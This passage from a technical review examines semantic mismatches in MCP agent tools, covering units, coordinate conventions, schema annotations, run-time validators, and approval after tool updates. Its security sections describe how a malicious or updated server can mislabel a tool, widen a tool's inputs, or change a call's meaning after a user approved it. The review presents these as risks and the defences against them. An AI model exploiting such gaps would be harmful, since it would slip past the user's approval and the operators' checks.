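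MCP's tool annotations don't cover any of this. They consist of a display title and four true-or-false hints about a whole tool: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside a closed environment. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, all about trust, sensitivity, secrets or governance. None of the five is among the accepted and final proposals in MCP's index, whose newest entry is dated 5 October 2026, and no title in that list concerns the meaning of individual fields. The closest is McBride and Hungerford's proposal, which opened tool schemas to the full JSON Schema vocabulary. An MCP interest group is working on annotations, but its charter limits it to recommendations.

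The March post suggests questions for judging any new annotation, and the three fields do well on two of them. They would change what a client does, since it could convert a value or stop the chain, and they would help it reason about combinations of tools. They do badly on a third, which asks whether an annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong, but a contract is useful only if it is true. According to the post, contracts belong in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. `coordinate_system` is closer to a contract because a false box format leads to a wrong crop. That is a reason to put it in the schema, next to the type it qualifies, and to check it against real values.

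### Units and reference systems in JSON Structure

The most detailed current work on such declarations is outside MCP, in JSON Structure, a schema language separate from JSON Schema. Its drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The units draft, *JSON Structure* (Vasters, 2026), adds a `unit` keyword for scientific units and a `currency` keyword for three-letter currency codes, so a field can declare `"unit": "m/s^2"` or `"currency": "EUR"`. Validators that don't support the extension must ignore both keywords. The draft expires on 11 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

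Currency codes would distinguish US dollars from Canadian dollars, which the plain label "dollars" didn't, but they would not fix the original refund. `order_total` is in cents and `issue_refund` is in dollars, yet both could truthfully declare `"currency": "USD"`, because the keyword specifies the currency, not whether the amount is in cents or dollars. A client that compared the two declarations would find them equal and pay out $4,200.

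The second draft, from August 2026 and also titled *JSON Structure* (Vasters, 2026), goes beyond units. It gives the example of two schemas that both declare a number in metres, where one means water level above a tide gauge's zero point and the other means height above a mathematical model of the Earth. The unit matches but the quantities aren't comparable. The draft adds keywords for reference systems, colour spaces, audio channels, code lists and links to outside vocabularies. Here is its declaration for a position in which longitude comes first:

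```json
"coordinateReferenceSystem": {
  "reference": "(identifier of the CRS84 definition)",
  "kind": "ogc-crs",
  "coordinates": ["lon", "lat"]
}
```

The identifier, shortened here, points to a published definition with a fixed order of axes, and `coordinates` maps the record's fields onto those axes. Software can therefore detect when two tools cite different coordinate systems, even if their fields have the same names. Vasters describes the draft's aim as making incompatibilities detectable, and the draft leaves conversion to other software.

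Two of the draft's rules would improve Tiwari and colleagues' proposal. Under the first, a fact gets a schema keyword if a program needs it before comparing or combining two values and it holds for every value of that type. Axis order meets both conditions. The size of a particular photograph meets only the first, so it belongs in the data, as in the `frame` object above. Under the second rule, every check returns valid, invalid or indeterminate. A program that can't find the definition it needs must report "indeterminate" rather than proceed as if the check had succeeded.

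The draft works less well for image tools than for maps and sensors. Its `semanticRole` keyword accepts only a fixed list of roles from scientific observation, such as the result, its quality and the time it applies to, so an object mask would need a link to an outside vocabulary. Few registries define pixel coordinates, so a developer would write a local system, whose origin and axis directions the draft puts in a prose description. Software could tell whether two tools cite the same local system, but not how to convert between different ones. The draft also has no keyword for box formats.

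MCP tools use JSON Schema, so their developers could borrow these keywords only as extra annotations. Another draft, *REST API Linked Data Keywords* (Polli, 2026), defines two keywords that add semantic information to JSON Schema itself and to OpenAPI, a standard for describing web interfaces. One links an object to a class in a published vocabulary, and the other supplies the context for interpreting its fields. Polli, who works for the Italian government's digital department, describes in a mailing-list message a plan to use the keywords across the interfaces of more than 12,000 public agencies. An editing tool checks whether the classes a schema cites exist in the national catalogue. The draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted.

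### Earlier attempts with web services

Web developers faced the same problem in the 2000s. The Web Services Description Language (WSDL) described a service's operations and messages in XML, much as an MCP tool definition does in JSON, and it too covered structure but not meaning. In 2007, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a standard to address this, *Semantic Annotations for WSDL and XML Schema* (SAWSDL). Its main attribute, `modelReference`, links part of an interface to a concept in an ontology, a machine-readable set of concepts and the relations between them.

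W3C's usage guide for *Semantic Annotations for WSDL and XML Schema* (2007) gives an example in which a buyer's request calls a product number `itemCode` and a supplier's service calls it `SKU`. If both fields link to the concept `PartNumber`, software can match them despite the different names. The buyer also sends `qty`, while the supplier expects `numBundles`, and the guide suggests that both may refer to the number of items. If both linked to a concept called `Quantity` and a bundle held 12 items, a buyer who wanted 24 items would be asking about 24 bundles, or 288 items. A shared concept shows that two fields have the same role but doesn't specify their units.

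SAWSDL also has attributes for conversion. A "lifting" mapping turns a service's XML into terms of the ontology, and a "lowering" mapping turns them back into XML. To pass data from one service to another, software lifts it with the first service's mapping and lowers it with the second's. With `n` formats, this takes `2n` mappings instead of the `n(n − 1)` adapters needed to convert each format directly into every other. That is 10 instead of 20 for the five mask formats in the vision audit, but six either way for the three box formats. The common form must also keep everything the formats contain, or lifting will lose information.

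#### Graded matching

Ontologies also let software accept near matches. Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues, in *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities*, proposed finding web services by comparing a description of the service wanted with descriptions of the services on offer. Their method, from 2002, grades each pair of outputs. Suppose a program asks for a mask of a dog, and the ontology treats dog masks as a kind of object mask and object masks as a kind of image region:

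| Grade, best first | Relation between the outputs | A service that offers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same concept | Dog masks |
| Plug-in | The offer is broader than the request | Image regions |
| Subsumes | The offer is narrower than the request | Poodle masks |
| Fail | Neither contains the other | Depth maps |

This order makes sense for a search. A service that offers image regions in general may well produce dog masks, whereas one limited to poodles can meet only part of the request. For composition, the middle two grades should change places, because a poodle mask is always safe to pass to a tool that accepts any dog mask, while an image region might be the ball. The name "plug-in" is also confusing, because Zaremski and Wing's plug-in match requires the supplied component to guarantee at least as much as the user needs, while here it may guarantee less. A client that applies these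 grades to tool outputs should accept "exact" and "subsumes" matches and treat "plug-in" as a reason to stop or check further.

Matching types also produced false positives, because two services can take and return the same concepts but do different things. In a mailing-list exchange with Paolucci, Evan Wallace of the US standards institute NIST asked how the method would reduce false positives. He noted that nobody had presented a detailed enough ontology of parameters, and said one might be difficult to create in the available languages.

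Logic alone also missed good matches. In *OWLS-MX*, Klusch, Fries and Sycara compared the words in the descriptions when logical matching failed, and found that this improved the results significantly. Language models compare words much better than the software of that time did, so a modern client could use declared fields where they exist and a model for the rest.

#### Why adoption stayed limited

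SAWSDL was a finished standard with a test suite, but semantic web services never became common. Several causes are relevant to the new proposal:

- W3C chose not to prescribe an ontology. Two developers could both follow the standard and link to unrelated concepts, which software could not compare. The survey *Semantic Web Service Search* also points out that SAWSDL leaves the handling of annotations entirely outside the language.
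- Annotation took a lot of work. *Semi-Automatic Annotation of Web Services*, a review of tools meant to help, calls the manual process difficult, costly and slow. It also reports no consensus on which parts of a service needed describing.
- Researchers lacked good evidence of the benefits. *Evaluation of Semantic Service Discovery* argues that the absence of established methods for comparing approaches was a major obstacle to progress.

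Many developers also moved from WSDL to simpler web interfaces that exchanged JSON, which SAWSDL's attributes were not designed for. Tiwari and colleagues' proposal currently shares the three listed weaknesses: it has no vocabulary, relies on developers to fill in the fields and has no comparative test.

#### EDAM in bioinformatics

EDAM, a narrower vocabulary, has lasted better. It is an ontology for bioinformatics with separate branches for topics, operations, types of data and file formats. The registry bio.tools uses EDAM terms to describe what thousands of programs do, take and return, and workflow software can use these descriptions to suggest chains of programs. EDAM's separation of data type from format resembles the distinction between role and encoding. For instance, a set of gene positions keeps its data type when a program converts it to another file format.

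The format can also determine the coordinate convention, as GeoJSON does for maps. BED and GFF are two common formats for positions on a genome. BED counts from 0 and GFF counts from 1, so a converter that knows the formats can adjust the numbers. But two files with the same data type and format may still use different reference genomes, and the same position on a chromosome can refer to different DNA in two versions of the human reference genome. EDAM terms describe a program's inputs and outputs in general, but the reference version usually depends on the particular file.

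EDAM's users work in one field, already share most of their file formats and have a community that maintains the terms. General-purpose tools lack these advantages, so EDAM's survival is better evidence for separate vocabularies in fields such as computer vision or payments than for one vocabulary that covers every MCP tool.

### Who would define the labels

Without an agreed vocabulary, two developers may use different words for the same thing or the same word for different things. To address this, Vasters's draft uses closed lists, where it defines what each value does, and open lists, where other organisations maintain the definitions. Software must not assume that a word from an open list means the same thing in two tools. It has to compare the identifiers of the definitions, and only a reviewed, exact mapping counts as evidence that different identifiers are equivalent.

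The three fields differ in how much agreement they need. Most conventions for a two-dimensional box can be described with short lists of options for the origin, the direction of each axis, the four numbers and their order, and the unit. Developers of vision tools could agree on these without agreeing on anything else. Modalities are more varied but have established names in many domains. Roles have no natural limit. It would make sense to standardise coordinates and units first, because their vocabulary is smallest and their adapters are often exact, and to let particular domains define their own roles.

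### What the declarations would cost

Developers will probably be slow to adopt these declarations, partly because the work falls on them while most of the benefit goes to people who combine their tools with others. MCP's existing annotations support this expectation. They consist of only a title and four hints, yet many servers omit them, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

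Language models could now do much of the work of filling in these fields. A tool's source code often shows which coordinate convention a box uses, and AI agents can read code and documentation in bulk, as one did for Singh and colleagues' audit. But that audit did not measure how accurately a model fills in a coordinate system, and some facts aren't in the code. If `order_total` copies a number from a database column called `amount`, a model can't tell from the function whether the column holds cents. It would have to find the database's documentation or compare a few records with real prices, and it should leave the field empty if it can do neither.

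Declaring a convention is useful even when a model can work it out, because the model that writes the declaration can read the source code, while the agent that later calls the tool usually sees only the tool's definition. A written declaration also needs checking only once, whereas an agent would have to repeat the inference in every task and might get a different answer.

Longer definitions take up space in the model's context. The three fields on the cropper's `box` come to about 300 characters, so 50 such sets would add about 15,000. A client that does the matching itself can remove these fields before passing the definitions to the model, though the model then can't use them when it plans. A schema could also use a single label for a common combination, such as "pixels from the top-left corner, corner and size". Caldeira also mentions fetching a tool's full schema only when the agent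 needs it.

### When a declaration is false or out of date

A schema can't guarantee that its declarations are true. The ground software for the Mars Climate Orbiter broke a written specification, and Wang and colleagues' count suggests that many Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool descriptions give parameters the wrong meaning. A malicious server can also mislabel its tools deliberately. MCP's post gives the example of a tool labeled read-only that deletes the user's files, and this risk is why MCP tells clients not to trust annotations from untrusted servers.

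A correct declaration can also become false later. Vasters lists recalibrated instruments, reordered channels and replaced code lists among the causes, and argues that an outdated annotation is more dangerous than a missing one. Careful software won't combine values when the annotation is missing, but an outdated annotation gives it no sign that anything is wrong.

For example, suppose the detector's developer had hard-coded the size 1456×819 and later moved to a model that works on the full 1920×1080 photograph. The detector would now correctly return 480 for the dog's left edge, but the adapter would still multiply that by 1.32 and put the edge at 633. Without the declaration and the adapter, the edge would have stayed at 480.

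Vasters requires schema authors to revise annotations in the same change that alters what a schema describes, but authors may not follow this rule. The image size is easier to keep accurate because the code that shrinks the photograph can report the size it used. Nothing reports the box format automatically, so if a new version of the detector returns a width and height instead of a second corner, the old label stays in place until somebody changes it.

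## Run-time checks and changes that a schema does not show

A client that relies on an outdated `box_format` label will misconvert every box, so it needs a way to test declarations against what tools do. Existing tool descriptions suggest that false or missing declarations would be common. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used static analysis and a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. They found that 2,170 tools (11.3%) had no description and 1,907 (9.9%) had one that disagreed with the code. About a third of the 2,214 servers had at least one tool with a mismatched description. One tool described as fetching weather forecasts fetched exchange rates.

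The true number of disagreements is probably somewhat higher. In a manual check of 400 tools, eight of the 200 flagged tools had no fault, and five of the 200 unflagged tools had one. At that second rate, the software would have missed nearly 380 of the roughly 15,100 tools it left unflagged, for a total of about 2,200. However, the disagreements are mainly false or vague claims about what a tool does and its side effects. Shi and colleagues give no separate count for wrong units or coordinate conventions.

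### What a run-time validator can detect

A run-time validator is code that examines the actual values in a call or result while the agent is working. If a value fails, the validator can stop the chain or prompt the agent to change its plan. Tiwari and colleagues found that only eight of their 91 vision servers checked a tool's output after a call. They built five kinds of validator, which the table illustrates with invented examples:

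| Validator | Detectable from the data alone | Not detectable from the data alone | What the validator also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Run lengths that don't add up to the image's size | Two corners in place of a corner and size | The box format |
| Coordinate convention | A box that extends beyond the image | A misread box that stays inside it | The axes, scale and reference image |
| Mask and image size | A 500×400 mask for a 1,000×800 photograph | A saliency mask in place of an object mask | What the mask's source guarantees |
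| Memory scope | A reference to an object that no longer exists | A mask from the previous frame of a video | The frame that the mask belongs to |
| Privilege | A file path that leads out of the permitted folder, if the rule is built in | Another user's `basket_id` | The caller's permissions |

For the last case, the Model Context Protocol specification advises servers with authenticated users to check the caller's authorisation on every call rather than treat an identifier as permission.

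A validator can detect more coordinate errors if it examines many boxes. When a tool misreads two corners as a corner and a size, the box extends beyond the image unless the object's centre is in the top-left quarter. If objects are spread evenly over the image, one box escapes the check with probability 1/4, but five independent boxes all escape with probability

`(1/4)^5 ≈ 0.1%`

This works because a tool normally uses the same convention on every call.

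The client can also check a detector's declared format by running the detector on a picture with a known answer. For example, the picture might contain a single rectangle, from 600 to 700 pixels across and from 100 to 300 pixels down. An output of `[600, 100, 700, 300]` means two corners with x first, `[600, 100, 100, 200]` means a corner and a size, and `[100, 600, 300, 700]` means two corners with y first.

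Roles are harder to check. In the photograph of the dog and the ball, the object mask, the saliency mask and the user's loop all have the same dimensions. A validator could run its own segmentation of the dog and compare the masks with it. The intersection over union would be 0.87 (96,000 / 110,000) for the saliency mask and 0.69 (96,000 / 140,000) for the loop. Any threshold strict enough to reject the saliency mask would also reject the loop, even though the loop works well for removing the dog. To tell them apart, the validator needs information about which tool made each mask, what that tool guarantees and what the next tool needs.

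In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) measured how many faults run-time checks detect. Their software learns rules from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive, a status comes from a short list, or two fields always have the same linear relation. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, the rules flagged 79.6% of the faults that produced no error message and 1.4% of correct results.

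The faults in that test may have suited the rules, so Panthi and Abdelfattah also tried faults modelled on real incidents, written by someone who had not seen the types of rule. Detection fell to about 46%. In one breakdown, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

Rules about a single result would also miss the refund error. For example, a rule that an order's total must equal the sum of its item prices passes whether the amounts are in cents or dollars. A rule that catches the error must cover both tools, for example by requiring that a refund never exceed the recorded payment, with both amounts in a known unit.

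Detecting a fault doesn't necessarily help the agent recover. When a result broke a rule, the software passed it to the agent with a warning and a list of tools to try. This raised task completion on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a separate test, a warning without the list gave no measurable improvement. For a unit mismatch, the warning could include the missing unit or a suitable adapter instead of the list.

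### Bridging scripts and declared adapters

Tiwari and colleagues found undocumented bridging scripts in 41% of deployments. These scripts work outside the declared tools to resize images, convert units or rearrange data between tools. They repair real mismatches, so deleting them would break chains that work.

The drawback of converting values in a script is that it hides the mismatch from later checks. Suppose a script divides the amount from `order_total` by 100 before passing it to `issue_refund`. If a new release of `order_total` returns dollars, the script will turn 42 into 0.42, and the customer will receive 42 cents instead of $42. A validator that runs after the script will accept 0.42 as a valid amount. A log that records only tool calls will show that `order_total` returned 42 and `issue_refund` received 0.42, but not why.

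A declared adapter can use the same arithmetic, but its declaration lists the convention it accepts, the convention it produces and the tool versions it supports. If the new release declares dollars, the client can skip an adapter that accepts only cents. If the developers don't update the release's declaration, a test can still reveal the change by running the tool and the adapter together on an order with a known price. Testing the adapter alone would miss the change, because the adapter's arithmetic is still the same.

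Test values need care because some hide errors. An amount of 0 converts to 0 whatever factor the adapter uses, and a point with equal x and y coordinates stays the same when the axes are swapped. Even a simple test would have caught the autoMate adapter that turned a 200-pixel scroll into 500 pixels. Tiwari and colleagues didn't compare bridging scripts with declared adapters, so it is unknown how many failures the change would prevent.

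### Finding missing checks before deployment

Developers can also look for missing checks without running the agent. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, the study that confirmed 335 failures, presents a tool for this called MalvaGuard. It searches source code and prompts for places where an agent reads the screen, calls the model or performs an action. For each one, it searches the surrounding function and any helper functions in the same file for an appropriate guard, such as code that confirms a click had an effect. If it finds none, it reports a defect.

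The researchers tested MalvaGuard on 20 further applications with 112 known defects. It reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real (57.3% precision), and missed 26 of the known defects (76.8% recall). In the browser agent skyvern, it correctly flagged a function that performed an action and immediately returned `completed=True` without checking the page. It also wrongly flagged a short pause after a key press, where the surrounding code already handled a failure.

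MalvaGuard found all the known parameter semantics errors, the category closest to a semantic mismatch, because the missing guard belonged near the call. It found a smaller share of the errors in locating targets on the screen, some of which are coordinate mismatches. For example, one file might halve the size of a screenshot while another sends the model's coordinates to the mouse. Neither file looks wrong by itself, so a checker would have to follow the coordinates from one file to the other and detect that nothing scales them back.

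### Security tests and renewed approval

Wrong assumptions about a tool can also create security problems. Tiwari and colleagues ran simulated security tests on 47 servers. They report that 89.0% of the servers had untyped connections between tools, and 41.0% had risks of privilege escalation (gaining access without permission) or data leakage.

These rates are unreliable. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of servers out of 47, or out of the 46 that the confidence intervals imply. Another table in the paper gives the same 41.0% for all 91 servers. Tiwari and colleagues also list eight types of threat but do not give a rate for each. An untyped connection is a weakness rather than a successful attack. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that some of their attack scenarios have no documented large-scale examples.

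The evidence is better for tools that change after a user has approved them. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, which runs commands on a computer. Version 0.1.34 accepted a command and a time limit, and version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which selects the program that interprets the command. A safety rule written for one shell may not work for another, so the user's original approval now covers more than it did.

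Developers call an update compatible if the new schema accepts every input the old one did, because every old call is still valid. An approval keeps its original scope only if the new schema accepts no inputs that the old one rejected. A compatible update therefore either leaves the set of accepted inputs unchanged or widens it, which expands the approval. Ameur and colleagues also count a change to a default value as widening, because it can alter the meaning of a call that omits the argument.

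They examined 604 releases of 39 server packages and found 580 compatible changes to tools' input schemas. Of these, 412 (71%) widened what a tool accepted. Most were not obviously dangerous, and the count includes arguments such as page limits. They reviewed the changes manually and found at least 76 that affected what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. These were concentrated in a few servers, and the sample consisted of official and popular packages, so 71% is not an estimate for all MCP tools.

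Asking the user about every change would be safer but more disruptive. Ameur and colleagues counted how often four rules would have requested approval again for existing tools:

| Rule | When it asks again | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the full definition | The schema or a description changes | 2,004 |
| Pin the input schema | The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| Compatibility | An old call might no longer be valid | 617 |
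| SchemaCaps | The new schema might allow something more | 645 |

The last two totals are similar, but the compatibility rule accepts all 412 widenings without asking, while SchemaCaps asks about each of them.

Ameur and colleagues also surveyed eight MCP clients, development kits and scanners. They found none that asks for approval again when an input schema widens, although they couldn't determine this for Claude Desktop or Cursor. Vercel's development kit has an optional check that reports changes.

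SchemaCaps doesn't examine output schemas, so it would not detect a detector's output schema switching from two corners to a corner and a size. It also can't detect a change in a tool's behaviour if the schema stays the same, as Ameur and colleagues state.

### When the meaning changes but the schema does not

MCP servers can notify clients when their list of tools changes, but the tools specification has no equivalent notice for a tool whose behaviour changes while its definition stays the same. Comparing definitions doesn't reveal such a change either. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) presents software that compares a tool's interface with a stored fingerprint and applies further rules about access and behaviour. In a synthetic test, the software detected all 35 unsafe cases and blocked none of the ten safe ones. Gupta leaves changes of meaning in the underlying service for future work.

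*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared releases of DBHub, an MCP server that connects agents to databases. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 accepted a call that changed the database, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. The relevant tool definition was identical in both versions, so a client could not have detected the difference by comparing definitions.

A call can also change meaning while it waits for approval. In version 1.4 of GitHub's server, a call to create a repository without the `private` argument makes it private, but in version 1.3 the same call makes it public. Suppose a model reads the 1.4 definition and leaves out the argument to create a private repository, but the operator returns to version 1.3 before the user approves the call. The call is still schema-valid, but the server creates a public repository. Kim and Kang reproduced this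 with the real server software and a recorder in place of GitHub. The two definitions differ in this case, but an ordinary MCP call doesn't record which one the model read.

The agent can avoid this error by always writing `private: true`, which means the same thing in both versions. Kim and Kang propose a more general remedy that ties each call to the version the model read. Another version may run the call only if the application authorised that substitution when the model made the call, based on an analysis of the new version's source code. In a test of six waiting calls, this method completed the three that stayed private and blocked the three that would have become public. Requiring the original version blocked all six. The method requires access to the source code and a reviewed analysis for each supported tool.

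*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tests a tool's behaviour without using its source code. When an organisation first approves a tool, the software records the tool's responses to a set of test calls, or probes. Later it repeats some of the probes and compares the responses. For example, if `order_total` returned 4200 for a stored test order and now returns 42, the comparison reveals a change even though both results satisfy the schema.

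Chen and colleagues repeated probes on 59 tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses changed by more than their normal variation, although the researchers had fixed the server versions. Three were weather tools with legitimate new content. Another three changed the form of their error messages after a reinstallation, because their development kit accepts two major versions of the library that validates inputs. The seventh, which recommends Amazon Web Services documentation, gradually returned different results. These cases show that a tool's responses can change even when its server version is fixed, though none is a clear case of a changed unit or convention.

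Probes can miss a change that affects only some inputs. If it affects a fraction `φ` of possible probes, the chance that at least one of `m` random probes reveals it is

`1 − (1 − φ)^m`

If a new release of `order_total` misreports only yen orders, which make up 5% of the possible probes, 20 probes have a 64% chance of revealing the error and 60 have a 95% chance. In a test with 16 agent tasks, Chen and colleagues replaced some tools with versions that returned wrong values. Checking the tools reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose probes didn't test the changed behavior.

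Probing is also unsuitable for tools such as `issue_refund`, because repeating the call would send more money unless the developer provides a test environment. And a changed response doesn't show which meaning is correct. If `order_total` now returns 42, somebody has to find out whether the developer changed the unit or corrected the price before the client can use a new adapter or record the new response as normal.
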